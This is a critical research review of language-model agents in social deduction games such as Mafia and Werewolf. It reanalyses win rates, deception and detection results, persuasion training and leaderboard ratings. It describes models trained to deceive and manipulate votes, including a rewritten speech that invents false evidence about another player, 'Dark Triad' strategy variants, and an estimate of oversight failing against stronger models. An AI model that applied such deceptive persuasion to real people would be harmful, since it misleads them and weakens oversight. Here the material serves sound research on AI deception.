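Two teams in the MindGames competition also built agents that estimate everyone's role before acting, and both agents improved most when playing town. RLGaming's entry in the Unlimited division ran on GPT-5-nano and divided its reasoning into beliefs (a probability of each role for each player), desires (its current aims) and intentions (its plans). The team also had the agent play batches of games against itself and collect rules of thumb from those it won. According to *MINDGAMES*, the agent's overall win rate rose in steps from 52 to 78 per cent. Its win rate as town rose from 16 to 60 per cent, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88 and 96 per cent.

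The overall figures average the two sides equally, although only a third of the seats in Secret Mafia are mafia. Weighted by the usual mix of roles, the overall figure would rise from 40 to 72 per cent. All the percentages are consistent with 25 games on each side. If that is how many were played, town wins rose from 4 to 15, which is probably too large a change to be luck.

Random voting would win 13 per cent of games as town and 87 per cent as mafia. The first version did about as well on either side, so its high win rate as mafia was not evidence of skill at deception. It already won 88 per cent of its games as mafia, which left room to gain at most 12 percentage points, and this partly explains why the gain was bigger as town.

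The other agent is Awu's two-part agent, built on GPT-5-mini. Its win rate as a town player rose from 8.3 per cent with minimal prompts to 75.0 per cent, a much larger gain than it made as mafia. The appendix of *MINDGAMES* describes it under the heading "Phoebus (team_awu)". The heading is almost certainly a mistake, because elsewhere the paper lists Phoebus and Awu as separate teams and credits Phoebus with Revac.

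The organisers describe these gains as ninefold for the town side and two and a half times for the mafia. If the test had 20 games, as the percentages suggest, the town side went from winning 1 game in 12 to winning 9 in 12. That improvement is too large to attribute to luck, but the "ninefold" figure is based on a single win in the comparison group.

Neither team reported Brier scores or published a comparison of its agent's role estimates with the real roles. More accurate suspicion is a plausible reason for the extra wins, since a town player has more to work out than a mafia player. But both agents also had better prompts and a clearer view of the game, and Awu's agent made no invalid moves.

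### A judge who only reads the transcript

The automatic detector in *Hidden in Plain Text* was an outside judge of this kind. GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of 35 games between GPT-4o agents and 28 between people recruited online, and named the two players it thought were mafia. It found the mafia less often in the games between models, and the paper concludes that language models deceive better than people.

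The judge read each game several times, first up to the end of day one, then up to the end of day two, and so on, without seeing the roles of eliminated players. The last column shows the chance that a judge would succeed in a ten-player game by guessing at random after ruling out the mafia's victims, who must be innocent.

| Transcript up to | Machine games | Human games | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
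| Day 1 | 31.4% | 46.4% | 37.8% |
| Day 2 | 51.4% | 57.1% | 41.7% |
| Day 3 | 68.8% | 73.9% | 46.4% |
| Day 4 | 78.0% | 62.5% | 52.4% |

The paper compares the judge's performance on every day with the same random baseline, which ignores the information from the killings, so some of the judge's apparent improvement from day to day comes from having fewer suspects. On day one of the machine games, the judge did no better than guessing.

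The paper also describes the models' advantage as consistent across days, but people were harder to detect on day four, which had only nine machine games and eight human ones. Overall, 58 of 111 detection attempts were correct for machine games and 51 of 87 for human games. Many of these attempts concern the same games, and a gap of this size could easily be chance.

Even a real difference would be hard to attribute to deception. The GPT-4o agents produced almost 30,000 words per game, while the human players produced about 430. The judge may have struggled to find anything useful in so much text, or the human players may have given themselves away by saying almost nothing. Both models are also long out of date. A fairer test would limit all players to the same number of words and use several judges, including humans.

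### Do models deceive better than they detect?

Researchers disagree about whether models are better at deceiving or at detecting deception. High win rates for the mafia and the results of *Hidden in Plain Text* suggest that they are better at deceiving, while Mirakhor argues the opposite. They disagree partly because they treat the two skills as if they had a common scale. In a game between copies of one model, each successful deception is also a failed detection, so the result depends as much on the rules as on either skill.

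Random voting provides a baseline for the town's results. In a game without special roles, if the town does clearly better than chance, the mafia have given away information. If it does worse, the mafia have actively misled the town or the town has wasted its votes.

Carrot-Parsnip, a small game designed for cheap tests of language models, is well suited to this comparison. Four of the five players are Carrots and one is secretly the Parsnip. After three rounds of discussion, the players vote once, and the Carrots win if at least three players vote for the Parsnip. There is no detective and nobody dies before the vote, so a group that always agreed on a random player would win 20 per cent of games. In 250 games between copies of GPT-4o mini, the Carrots won 25.2 per cent, so they could barely tell the Parsnip from the other players.

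The game's designer then had five inexpensive models play each other. As Carrots, Grok 4.1 Fast won 78 per cent of its games, while the other four won between 22 and 32 per cent. As the Parsnip, Grok won 64 per cent, in the middle of a range from 50 to 76. (The published table has these two columns swapped, but the designer's comments and the earlier 25.2 per cent fit only this reading.) Grok was therefore far better than the others at detecting deception, but no better at deceiving. As the Parsnip, every model won less than the 80 per cent expected from blending in perfectly. The designer thinks this is because Parsnips were too quick to accuse others without good evidence, which is when player 4's suspicion of the accuser rises.

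Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing the Parsnip against Grok, won all 20 games, which were played under two slightly different sets of rules. Against copies of itself, it won five games, lost three and drew one. A model that reliably catches weak liars can therefore lose every game to a better one. Nine games are too few to show which side has the advantage when the same model plays both.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied mismatches in ability between an overseer and a model trying to evade it, using Mafia as one of four games. They estimated that oversight in Mafia would succeed 13.5 per cent of the time if the model were 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer in general ability. But in any game, a player rated 400 Elo points below the opponent has only about a 9 per cent chance of winning. The estimate is a reason to worry about weak overseers,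 but it doesn't show that deceiving is easier than detecting deception when the two models are equally capable.

By the same test, RLGaming's improved agent was 47 points above chance as a town player and 9 points above it as mafia. This favours detection, but the mafia's chance rate is so high that the agent could hardly have gained more as mafia than as town. In AmongUs-X, crewmates facing two impostors had suspicions no more accurate than chance, yet suspicion of the impostors still rose slightly after they talked. Neither result clearly shows whether agents are better at detection or deception.

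The evidence shows that models' skill at deceiving others and their skill at detecting deception can improve separately. Grok had only one of these skills in Carrot-Parsnip, and Bauer's reasoning models were the best at identifying roles in Secret Hitler but the worst at hiding their own. Much stronger models show a similar split in Blood on the Clocktower. Blanco reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lie almost equally well, but that OpenAI's are harder to fool.

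## Persuasion, and how influence on votes is measured

A town player who has identified the mafia must still persuade other players to vote with it. Persuasion here means changing other players' beliefs or votes through statements, whether true or false.

### Persuading with the truth and lying without persuading

Persuasion and lying can each occur without the other. On the first day of the example game, player 1, the detective, truthfully says that player 2 is mafia, and player 4 votes against player 2. If player 4 would have voted differently without that claim, player 1 has persuaded it without deceiving anyone. Player 2 falsely replies that it is the real detective and that player 1 is mafia. Only player 5 sides with player 2, but player 5 is its partner and already knows the truth, so player 2's attempt to deceive persuades nobody.

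The lie may still have had some effect. Perhaps player 4 was almost certain about player 2 before the reply and is only 60 per cent sure afterwards, which is not enough to change its vote. A player can also change its vote without changing its beliefs, for example by joining others to avoid a split vote. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to measure beliefs or votes.

A speech can also lead people to a true conclusion while misleading them about the reasons. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Werewolf. The seer, player 2, had checked player 5 overnight and found that player 5 was a werewolf. The agent's first draft reported this. A second model, trained to make speeches more persuasive, replaced the draft with an argument that player 5's "quick, silent agreement" with another player's accusation the day before was a typical werewolf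 tactic. It then asked player 3 for an opinion, and player 3 promised to vote for player 5.

The new version protected the seer by hiding how it knew. It was also wrong about player 5, who had not been silent but had openly said that the accuser had a point. Player 3, an honest villager, replied that it remembered the incident.

### Why public accusations matter

Suppose three town players and two mafia are about to vote. Each town player has a different main suspect, but all three have some doubts about player 2, who is mafia. If nobody speaks, none of them knows that the others share these doubts, so they split their votes and the two mafia, voting together, choose who is eliminated. If player 1, a town player, accuses player 2, the other two can join in without changing their minds about anyone, and player 2 is eliminated by three votes to two. The mafia can do the same to an innocent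 player whom several people mildly distrust.

An accusation also commits the accuser, who will have to explain any later vote for someone else. *SocialGym* tests this kind of commitment by using a language model to identify calls for a joint vote, then checking whether each caller votes for the player they named. This measures whether callers vote as they proposed, but not whether other players follow them.

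The accused player has to reply, which gives the others something new to judge. Zhang and colleagues argue that influence spreads from speaker to speaker because each reply becomes part of what later players read, and because players tend to stick to positions they have taken in public. They base this argument on theories of human persuasion and did not test whether language models behave the same way.

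Foaster recorded a Werewolf discussion in which the software asked the villagers, after each message, how willing they were to eliminate Nina, who was a wolf. Eve, the seer, had learned Nina's role overnight but did not reveal this. Eve argued instead from the earlier vote for mayor, in which only Mona, the other wolf, had supported Nina. Eve's willingness to eliminate Nina was 100 per cent throughout. The table shows the other three villagers' answers.

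| Message | Bob | Hugo | Liam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve accuses Nina | 50 → 58% | 60 → 62% | 45 → 55% |
| Liam points out the link between Nina and Mona | 58 → 64% | 62 → 66% | 55 → 70% |
| Hugo presses Mona to explain | about 65% | 66 → 75% | 70 → 75% |
| Nina and Mona give near-identical defences | about 65% | 75 → 73% | 75 → 70% |
| Bob says it will vote for Nina | 65 → 85% | 73 → 85% | 70 → 80% |

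Foaster identifies Bob's announcement as the turning point. But when Liam, Hugo and Bob spoke, the speaker's own answer changed the most each time. Speaking in public may have hardened their views, or they may have made up their minds first and spoken because of it. A record of a single game is not enough to tell which.

### Replaying the vote without the speech

The simplest way to measure influence is to count how many players vote the way a speaker urged. This usually overstates the speaker's influence, because some of those players would have voted that way anyway.

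Suppose player 3 in the example game responds to the two rival detective claims by saying, "I believe player 1. Let's vote for player 2." Players 1 and 4 then vote for player 2, so by a simple count player 3 influenced two votes. To measure the speech's actual effect, researchers can restart the game from just before it, run the vote many times with the speech and many times without it, and compare the results. The percentages below are invented.

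| Voter | Votes for player 2 in the original game? | Replays with the speech | Replays without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 (detective) | Yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Player 4 (villager) | Yes | 80% | 55% | +25 points |
| Players 2 and 5 (mafia) | No | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The speech was worth a quarter of a vote rather than two. It still mattered a great deal, because player 4 had the deciding vote and the speech raised the chance of eliminating player 2 from 55 to 80 per cent.

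For each voter, the effect is

P(votes for the target, with the speech) − P(votes for the target, without the speech).

Researchers can run such a test on a language-model agent but not on a person, who would remember the first run. They must restore the agent's memory and notes along with the game, and they need many runs because the same model can vote differently on the same text. With 20 replays of each kind, a difference between 80 and 55 per cent could still be due to chance, but with 100 of each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

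Researchers also have to choose what to compare the speech with. If they delete it, player 3 seems to have said nothing, and the other players may find its silence suspicious. Replacing the speech with a neutral remark of the same length avoids this. Replacing it with one that makes the same argument in a different tone would show whether the tone affected the votes.

Later messages raise a similar problem. If researchers keep them unchanged, the messages may refer to a speech that no longer exists. If the agents write new ones, the comparison also captures the speech's indirect effects through other players' replies. Yang and colleagues came close to this method when they had models rate players before and after reading an accusation, but they recorded stated beliefs rather than votes.

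### Manipulation scores in Foaster's Werewolf games

Most published measures of influence lack such a comparison. Foaster had seven models play each other in ten games per pair, 210 in all. Each game had six players, including two wolves, a seer and a witch. The players first elected a mayor, who broke ties in later votes. Each day's discussion had three rounds.

Foaster's main measure, "manipulation success", is the share of days on which the group eliminated a villager when a given model was playing the wolves. The last row shows the approximate share if everyone voted at random. It gives ranges because the chance of eliminating a villager depends on who has already died.

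| Model playing the wolves | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2 | 53% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14% | 0% |
| Random votes | 60–67% | 50–75% |

Foaster concludes that most of the models could force a wrong elimination early but struggled to keep up their cover. Compared with random voting, though, only GPT-5 shows any sign of having misled the villagers. The other wolves were eliminated about as often as they would have been under random voting, or more often, so they probably gave themselves away.

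GPT-5's result is far too high to be luck, but its speeches may not explain all of it. GPT-5 almost always won the mayor's office, which gave it the deciding vote in a tie. In one game, playing a wolf, it announced that it would break any tie against a villager named Charlie. Other players then had a reason to vote against Charlie even if they found the case for doing so unconvincing.

Foaster measures resistance to manipulation by how often villagers eliminate a wolf on the first day and how rarely they eliminate their own seer or witch. The first measure mostly counts the same events as manipulation success, from the villagers' side. The second also includes mistakes that the wolves did little to cause. In one game, the witch revealed whom it had saved, denied being the witch, and then argued that no real witch would reveal that. A villager pointed out the contradiction, and the group eliminated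 the witch. All the messages Foaster quotes from that argument came from the village side, but the manipulation score would count the elimination in the wolves' favor.

### Voting networks in the Impostor Game

Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* studies influence on a larger scale, using a much shorter game. Three of the four players receive the same secret word, and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. All four describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Nine models played 90,720 games under five versions of the rules.

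Fu treated the votes as a network and compared each player's position in it with a measure of influence called coalition efficiency. More central players tended to have more influence, with a correlation of about 0.87, but this doesn't show that a central position makes a player influential. A persuasive player may become central because others follow it, or a player may simply agree with a majority that would have formed anyway. If both measures were calculated from the same votes, that overlap may also explain part of the correlation.

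The game provides better causal evidence on speaking order. Fu randomised the order, so differences between the players who spoke early and late cannot explain its effect. Speaking in the middle or late lowered the impostor's chance of winning by 1.11 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.64). This is tiny compared with the overall range of impostor win rates, from 27.8 to 69.0 per cent.

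### Training a model to persuade

Zhang and colleagues changed what agents said and then looked at who won. They describe each turn as a Stackelberg competition, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The current speaker is the leader, and it chooses its words according to how the next speaker, the follower, is likely to reply.

The training has four steps:

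1. A commercial language model reads the game, drafts a speech, and writes three replies it would like to hear from the next player and three it would not.
2. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrites the draft in eight different ways.
3. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, stands in for the next player. For each version of the speech, the software calculates how likely this model would be to give each of the six replies.
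4. The small model learns to favour the versions that scored above the average of the eight.

The score for a speech u is

R(u) = Σ log P(desired reply | u) − Σ log P(undesired reply | u),

where each sum covers three replies. With one reply of each kind, a speech that made the desired reply four times as likely as the undesired one would score log 4, or about 1.4. If both replies were equally likely, the speech would score 0.

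The eight versions differ only in wording, so this is a form of the replay described above. But the score is based on a stand-in model's expected replies, not on votes. During training, the stand-in also knew the next player's real role, which the speaker in a real game would not know.

For each game, the researchers used 4,000 turns from 500 recorded games and trained for about 50 hours on four graphics processors. They tested the result in seven-player Werewolf, Avalon and One Night Ultimate Werewolf, which has one night and one vote. Only one side used rewritten speeches. Every figure in the table is a win rate over 50 games.

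| Speeches | Werewolf: village | Werewolf: wolves | Avalon: good | Avalon: evil | One Night: village | One Night: wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 80% | 72% | 16% | 56% | 40% |
| Rewritten by the small model before training | 22% | 82% | 70% | 20% | 60% | 44% |
| Trained only to avoid undesired replies | 18% | 80% | 72% | 20% | 54% | 40% |
| Trained only to obtain desired replies | 46% | 82% | 74% | 42% | 70% | 50% |
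| Trained on both | 52% | 88% | 72% | 50% | 76% | 46% |

This is good evidence that speeches can decide games. The method changed only what agents said, while the same underlying agent still chose their votes and night actions, yet the village's wins in Werewolf rose from 9 to 26. Just asking the small model to be more persuasive had little effect, so the training must have mattered.

In Werewolf, the honest side improved most clearly. The wolves improved only from 40 wins to 44, which could be luck. If everyone voted at random and nobody was saved, the wolves would win 92 per cent of games. In Avalon, the evil side rose from 8 wins to 25 and the good side did not improve. The same training can therefore help honest players in one game and deceivers in another. In both games, most of the benefit went to the side that had been losing.

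The gains were much smaller when Zhang and colleagues mixed six types of agent in the same games. Over 500 games of Werewolf, rewriting the speeches raised one agent's overall win rate from 35.0 to 39.7 per cent and another's from 38.6 to 44.7. Each type filled about 580 seats, so the margin of error is around six points. A single persuasive player among seven may have less effect than a full team of such players.

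The experiment does not show what made the speeches persuasive, because the rewritten versions were longer and changed the arguments as well as the tone. Zhang and colleagues also found that the next player's actual replies became more similar to the desired ones during training, with a similarity score rising from 0.53 to 0.73. But the score does not include votes, and although it compares texts by meaning, two replies about the same suspect can score as similar even if they disagree.

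Sixteen volunteers then each played five games with six agents. With rewritten speeches, the weaker agent's win rate rose from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent and the stronger one's from 41.3 to 44.1 per cent. The volunteers won 40.0 per cent of their games. Each agent played about 80 games, so both gains could be luck.

The paper also reports that people voted against the rewritten agents less often, but the figures can't be right as described. If all types of agent appeared equally often, the one human in each game would have cast about five and a half votes. Such a game has at most two rounds of voting unless a night or a vote passes without a death.

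The method also worked in simulated bargaining, after separate training for that task. A buyer agent closed 46.8 per cent of its deals, up from 33.2 per cent, and its share of the gains rose from 39.8 to 56.5 per cent.

### Revac and its four tones

The two leading teams in the Unlimited division of MindGames, Phoebus (with Revac) and CerebrAI, also experimented with how their agents spoke. Revac, which won the division, has a private reviewer that uses a graph of links from one player to another. An accusation adds a negative link, a defence adds a positive one, and a vote adds a strongly negative one. If two players keep defending each other, the reviewer can flag them as possible partners. If many negative links point to one player, it can assess whether the group is about to eliminate an innocent.

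The last version then chooses one of four tones for the public message:

- **Aggressive**, to force a suspect to answer. In one example, Revac tells a silent player to reveal its role immediately and threatens to vote against it otherwise.
- **Withdrawing**, to avoid attention. As mafia, Revac plays a flustered villager who is confused about why anyone suspects it.
- **Logically anchoring**, to unite the group behind one piece of evidence. Revac calls a detective's reported result the "one confirmed fact" and dismisses any objection as a mafia distraction.
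- **Contrarian**, to question a majority that has formed too easily.

These messages differ in content as well as tone. The aggressive message makes a threat and demands a role claim, and the anchoring message treats another player's claim as proven. If one of them won more votes, the tone might not be the reason.

Arya and colleagues call the choice of tone "invaluable", but they did not compare games with and without it. Their examples list the intended effect of each message but do not measure how other players responded. They did test three versions of the agent on 13 difficult game situations, scoring how many roles each identified and how well it explained its reasoning. Adding the tone step raised the combined score from 0.66 to 0.80 with GPT-5-mini, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.72 with GPT-5 and from 0.68 to 0.65 with Kimi-K2.

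These scores have almost no bearing on persuasion. Revac chooses its tone after it has analysed the roles, so the tone should not affect how many roles it identifies correctly. The differences in score probably come from other changes between versions or from chance. A direct test would be to take the reviewer's conclusion at a given moment, express it in each of the four tones at equal length, and replay the vote for each.

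Some games suggest that a player's manner affects the vote. Foaster describes one in which the seer correctly announced on the first day that the mayor was a wolf. The mayor called the accusation rushed and divisive without discussing the seer's evidence, and the village eliminated the seer. But nobody replayed that vote with a calmer accusation or a less dignified reply, so the game can't show whether manner decided it.

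### CerebrAI's 25 versions

CerebrAI, which came second, built its agent on GPT-5. The agent first reduces the discussion to votes, accusations, defences and inconsistencies. It then guesses what each player might be thinking or planning, checks those guesses against the evidence, and looks for unexpected behaviour as a possible sign of deception.

The team tried about 25 versions. Version 14 introduced the filtering step, and a variant of it focused on persuasive reasoning. Versions 16 and 17 modelled the "Dark Triad" of personality traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), versions 19 and 20 focused on analytical reasoning, and version 21 used strategies for influencing others. Version 25, the final one, combined analytical reasoning with deception detection.

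*MINDGAMES* describes this history differently in its main text and its appendix. The main text says that the team converged on influence-focused strategies, and uses this to argue that tone is a decisive factor in social deduction. According to the detailed account in the appendix, the team moved on from those strategies four versions before the end. If anything, the final agent put more emphasis on reading other players than on persuading them.

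The paper gives no results for most of the versions, so readers cannot tell whether the influence strategies failed or the team just had a better idea. The persuasive variant of version 14 also played in the final stage and rated below version 25, but by less than the combined uncertainty of the two ratings. The versions differed in more than tone, so even a clear gap would not have isolated its effect.

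## Win rates and ratings, and what a leaderboard place shows

RLGaming's agent came first in the Efficient division of the MindGames final, and Revac_8 came first in the Unlimited division. These results would show that the two agents were the best at deceiving others and at catching deceivers only if an agent's wins reflect its own skill, the rating system turns wins into a fair ranking, and the agents' play, rather than technical failures, decided the games. All three assumptions are doubtful in Secret Mafia.

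### How much of a win belongs to the agent

Everyone on the winning side wins, including players who died early. An agent is on the town side in two thirds of its games. If the mafia choose their first victim at random and the doctor saves nobody, the agent dies on the first night in a quarter of those games, so it wins or loses about one game in six without speaking. In the example game, player 0 gets the same reward as player 1, whose accusation exposed the first mafia player.

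Roles matter too. The mafia would win most games even if everyone voted at random, so an agent that often draws the mafia role looks better than it is. *MINDGAMES* measures this effect with a "role advantage":

A(m, r) = w(m, r) − w̄(m)

Here w(m, r) is the share of games that agent m wins in role r, and w̄(m) is the unweighted average of its win rates in the four roles. The organisers found that agents usually had a positive advantage as mafia and a negative one as detective, doctor or villager.

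Role advantage reflects the game more than the agent, and it can shrink when an agent improves. RLGaming's Unlimited agent, for example, first won 88 per cent of its games as mafia and 16 per cent as town, while the final version won 96 per cent as mafia and 60 per cent as town. If each version did equally well in all three town roles, the agent's average over the four roles rose from 34 to 69 per cent, and its mafia advantage fell from 54 points to 27. Comparing different agents' win rates as mafia would be a more useful way to find out which one lies best.

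The organisers recommend reporting results by role, but their final rankings give only one win rate per agent. Luck also makes these rates imprecise. RLGaming's Efficient agent won 95 of 130 games, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Revac_8 won 43 of 52, with a margin of about 10.

### How TrueSkill updates a rating

The competition ranked agents by TrueSkill, which Microsoft Research developed to match players on Xbox. TrueSkill describes each player's skill with two numbers, an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ. A new player starts with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and the player's true skill should lie within 2σ of μ 95 per cent of the time.

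Heungsub Lee (2018), in *TrueSkill*, the documentation for a Python version of the method, gives an example with two new players. After one game, the winner's estimate rises from 25 to 29.4 and the loser's falls to 20.6. Both uncertainties shrink to 7.17. The size of the change is

change in μ = (σ² / c) × v, where c = √(nβ² + sum of all players' σ²).

Here n is the number of players, and β is a constant, 4.17, for how much a player's performance varies from game to game. The factor v is larger for more surprising results. For two new players, c is 13.2 and v is about 0.83, which gives a change of 4.4. The change is larger when a weaker player wins, and smaller when the estimate of a player's skill is already fairly certain.

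Team games need more matches, because each result gives less information about any one player. According to Lee, 12 matches are enough to estimate a player's skill in one-against-one games, but teams of four need 46 and teams of eight need 91. The minimum of 50 games in the MindGames final was therefore not large. After 130 games of Secret Mafia, RLGaming's rating still had an uncertainty of 2.8, compared with 0.8 for the STARS team's agent after 163 games of the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

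### The final rankings

The table shows all seven ranked agents in the Efficient division and a selection from the top ten in the Unlimited division.

| Agent | Division | Rating | Games | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | Efficient | 27.2 ± 2.8 | 130 | 73.1% |
| Tungsten | Efficient | 23.8 ± 2.8 | 132 | 64.4% |
| Odyssean | Efficient | 18.4 ± 2.9 | 106 | 46.2% |
| Revac-online | Efficient | 12.5 ± 2.8 | 122 | 48.4% |
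| Order of the Phoenix | Efficient | 6.1 ± 2.8 | 132 | 13.6% |
| Corleone | Efficient | 5.4 ± 3.8 | 79 | 32.9% |
| ZeroR | Efficient | 5.2 ± 3.0 | 97 | 20.6% |
| Revac_8 | Unlimited | 13.9 ± 3.3 | 52 | 82.7% |
| CerebrAI, version 25 | Unlimited | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 50 | 82.0% |
| CerebrAI, version 14u | Unlimited | 4.7 ± 2.8 | 50 | 66.0% |
| RLGaming | Unlimited | 3.2 ± 2.6 | 52 | 75.0% |
| Awu, version 1 | Unlimited | −0.1 ± 2.8 | 53 | 77.4% |
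| gpt-oss-120b | Unlimited | −3.7 ± 1.3 | 538 | 50.6% |

Some of these ratings seem inconsistent with the agents' win rates. Revac_8 won a larger share of its games than RLGaming's Efficient agent but has about half the rating. CerebrAI's version 25 won 82 per cent of its games and still ended far below the starting rating of 25. In the Unlimited division, Awu's first version won more often than CerebrAI's version 14u but has a lower rating.

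The two divisions formed separate pools, which explains part of this. An agent's rating depends on whom it played with and against, so ratings from different pools aren't on the same scale, and the organisers advise against comparing the divisions directly. But separate pools alone don't explain why an agent that won four games in five finished 17 points below its starting rating.

### Did the competition rate the sides as teams?

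A likely explanation is that TrueSkill adds up the ratings of teammates. Lee's documentation includes a formula for the chance that one team beats another:

P(team 1 wins) = Φ((sum of μ in team 1 − sum of μ in team 2) / c)

Φ turns a number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 50 per cent. The formula works well when teams are the same size. In Secret Mafia, a town of four new players has a total rating of 100, and a mafia of two has 50. With c at 22.8, the formula gives the town a 98.6 per cent chance of winning, although in practice the mafia usually have the advantage.

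The next table shows what a first game between six new players would do to their ratings, using the default settings in Lee's package.

| Result | Each mafia player | Each town player | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town wins | 25 → 24.9 | 25 → 25.1 | 25.0 |
| Mafia win | 25 → 32.9 | 25 → 17.1 | 22.4 |

A win for the mafia would move the ratings about 60 times as far as a win for the town. It would also lower the average, because four players would each lose as much as two players each gain. The ratings would keep falling with more games until the formula no longer favoured the larger side. For equally good players, that happens at a rating of about zero, or below zero if the mafia win more than half the time.

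Neither *MINDGAMES* nor the TextArena paper explains how the competition grouped players for rating. Guertler and colleagues write only that TrueSkill suits both team and individual games. But the final ratings are what one would expect if the competition rated each side as a team. The seven Efficient agents average about 14 in Secret Mafia, while those in the other three games average between 24 and 26, close to the starting value. In those games, players compete alone or in teams of equal size, so gains and losses roughly cancel out.

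This would also explain the low ratings in the Unlimited division. Its agents played alongside baselines whose ratings the organisers had fixed at their Stage I values. If those values had already fallen to around zero over thousands of games, they would have lowered the newcomers' ratings too. The gpt-oss-120b entry won half of its 538 games and ended at −3.7, about where an ordinary agent's rating should settle.

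Summing teammates' ratings may also have affected the order within each division. When ratings are well above zero, town is expected to win, so a town win changes ratings little. An agent therefore rises mainly by winning as mafia and falls mainly by losing as town. Two agents with the same overall win rate can have different ratings if one of them drew the mafia role more often. CerebrAI's version 25 and Revac_8 won almost exactly the same share of their games, but their ratings are six points apart.

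The organisers suggest that opponents' failures inflated the Efficient agents' ratings. Their evidence is that Efficient agents have positive ratings despite a total reward near zero, while Unlimited agents have higher rewards but lower ratings. A positive rating is weak evidence of inflation, however, because every agent started at 25 and most of the Efficient agents ended lower.

The uncertainties also make the order of the top places unclear. RLGaming and Tungsten are 3.4 points apart, with an uncertainty of 2.8 each, and the difference in their win rates could be luck. But RLGaming's win rate of 73.1 per cent is too far above Odyssean's 46.2 per cent to be luck.

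### What happens after an invalid move

The four MindGames games treat invalid moves differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the software replaces an invalid move with "cooperate". In Colonel Blotto, two invalid moves in a row lose the game, and in Codenames, a single illegal clue loses it.

If a detective or doctor in Secret Mafia chooses an invalid target at night, the software silently corrects the choice. An agent that casts an invalid vote gets another try, but a second failure removes it from the game. The organisers call this kind of voting error fatal.

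Of the 882 games in the final stage, 444 (50.3 per cent) contained at least one error, down from 77.9 per cent in Stage I. In about 80 per cent of the affected games the software could not read an agent's output, and in the rest an agent broke a rule. The organisers' listed errors also add up to 444, so they probably counted one per game, and the real number of errors is likely to be higher.

*MINDGAMES* is inconsistent about what happens after a player makes a fatal error. In its table of rules, the game continues without that player, but its error statistics count "games terminated" by such errors. Either outcome is possible. If a death on the first night is followed by a town player dropping out during the first vote, two town players face two mafia, and the mafia win at once. If a mafia player drops out instead, three town players face one mafia player, and the game can continue.

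The published results imply that when a player made a fatal error, its teammates must have lost with it in many games. Odyssean made no errors in its 106 games, 46 of which ended with another player's fatal error, and it won 49 in total. If a fatal error had given a win to all the other players, Odyssean would have won all 46 of those games and only 3 of the other 60, far fewer than even random voting would produce.

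### One faulty agent in a pool of seven

The errors were concentrated in a few agents. The table shows the organisers' figures for the five best Efficient agents.

| Agent | Games | Games with its own errors | Games with others' errors | Games without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 4 | 129 | 1 |
| Tungsten | 132 | 10 | 131 | 1 |
| Odyssean | 106 | 0 | 105 | 1 |
| Revac-online | 122 | 11 | 121 | 1 |
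| Order of the Phoenix | 132 | 111 | 92 | 1 |

Order of the Phoenix made errors in 84 per cent of its games. If six of the seven ranked agents play in each game and they take equal turns sitting out, each agent plays in 86 per cent of games. An agent with this error rate would then spoil 72 per cent of all games, even if the other six made no errors. In a two-player game with the same seven agents, it would spoil only 24 per cent.

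Its actual effect was smaller because other agents were making errors in the same games. The figures in the table imply that both it and at least one other agent made errors in 72 of its 132 games. In 39 games only it made errors, and in 20 only others did. If it had played without errors and nothing else had changed, 40 of its games would have been error-free instead of 1.

Other agents made errors in 92 of Order of the Phoenix's games. The top four made errors in at most 25 games between them, so at least 67 of the 92 games included errors by someone else. If the pool contained only the seven ranked agents, Corleone or ZeroR must have made errors in each of those 67 games.

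The Unlimited division had errors too. The seven Efficient agents' records cover roughly 133 to 150 separate games, nearly all with errors, so around 40 per cent of the remaining games in the final must have had them. Agents need not be very careless to produce a rate like that. If each of six players independently makes an error in 11 per cent of its games, half of all games will contain at least one.

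### What the errors did to the ranking

The organisers call the problem an error-survival confound, meaning that an agent can rise because others make invalid moves, without being better at the game. They propose two warning signs for competitions of this kind. If more than about 30 per cent of games contain errors, and games that end through errors typically do so before half their expected length, the ranking mostly reflects how well agents cope with other agents' failures. Secret Mafia had both. Half of its games contained errors, and those that ended through errors lasted, on average, fewer than 3 of the expected 8 to 12 turns. The organisers describe its rankings as "preliminary and robustness-dominated".

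But errors by other players helped the top agents less than this suggests. The organisers count errors by "opponents", which in their dataset means all the other players in a game, including teammates. Roles are dealt at random, and any other player is a teammate 47 per cent of the time, so a player that makes errors hurts an agent almost as often as it helps.

The average benefit to the mafia is small. Suppose everyone votes at random, nobody is saved, and one player survives the first night but then drops out because of invalid votes. With probability 3/5 that player is on the town side, and the mafia win at once. Otherwise the player is mafia, and the remaining three town players have a 1/4 chance of voting out the other mafia member. The mafia win 90 per cent of these games, compared with 87 per cent when nobody drops out.

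| | Win rate if the player votes normally | Win rate if it drops out |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty player | 42.7% | 30.0% |
| Each of the other five, on average | 36.8% | 38.0% |

The faulty player loses almost 13 points, while the others gain about one point each. Errors therefore lower the ratings of the agents that make them and mainly add luck to everyone else's. This is consistent with the result for Order of the Phoenix, which won only 13.6 per cent of its games and sits at the bottom of the Efficient table. Errors don't explain why RLGaming beat Odyssean so clearly, since Odyssean made none and RLGaming made a few.

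RLGaming's lead over Odyssean probably reflects better play. But nearly every game contained errors and the rankings don't separate roles, so they can't show whether RLGaming was better at lying, finding liars or winning votes.

### Clean games and fixed opponents

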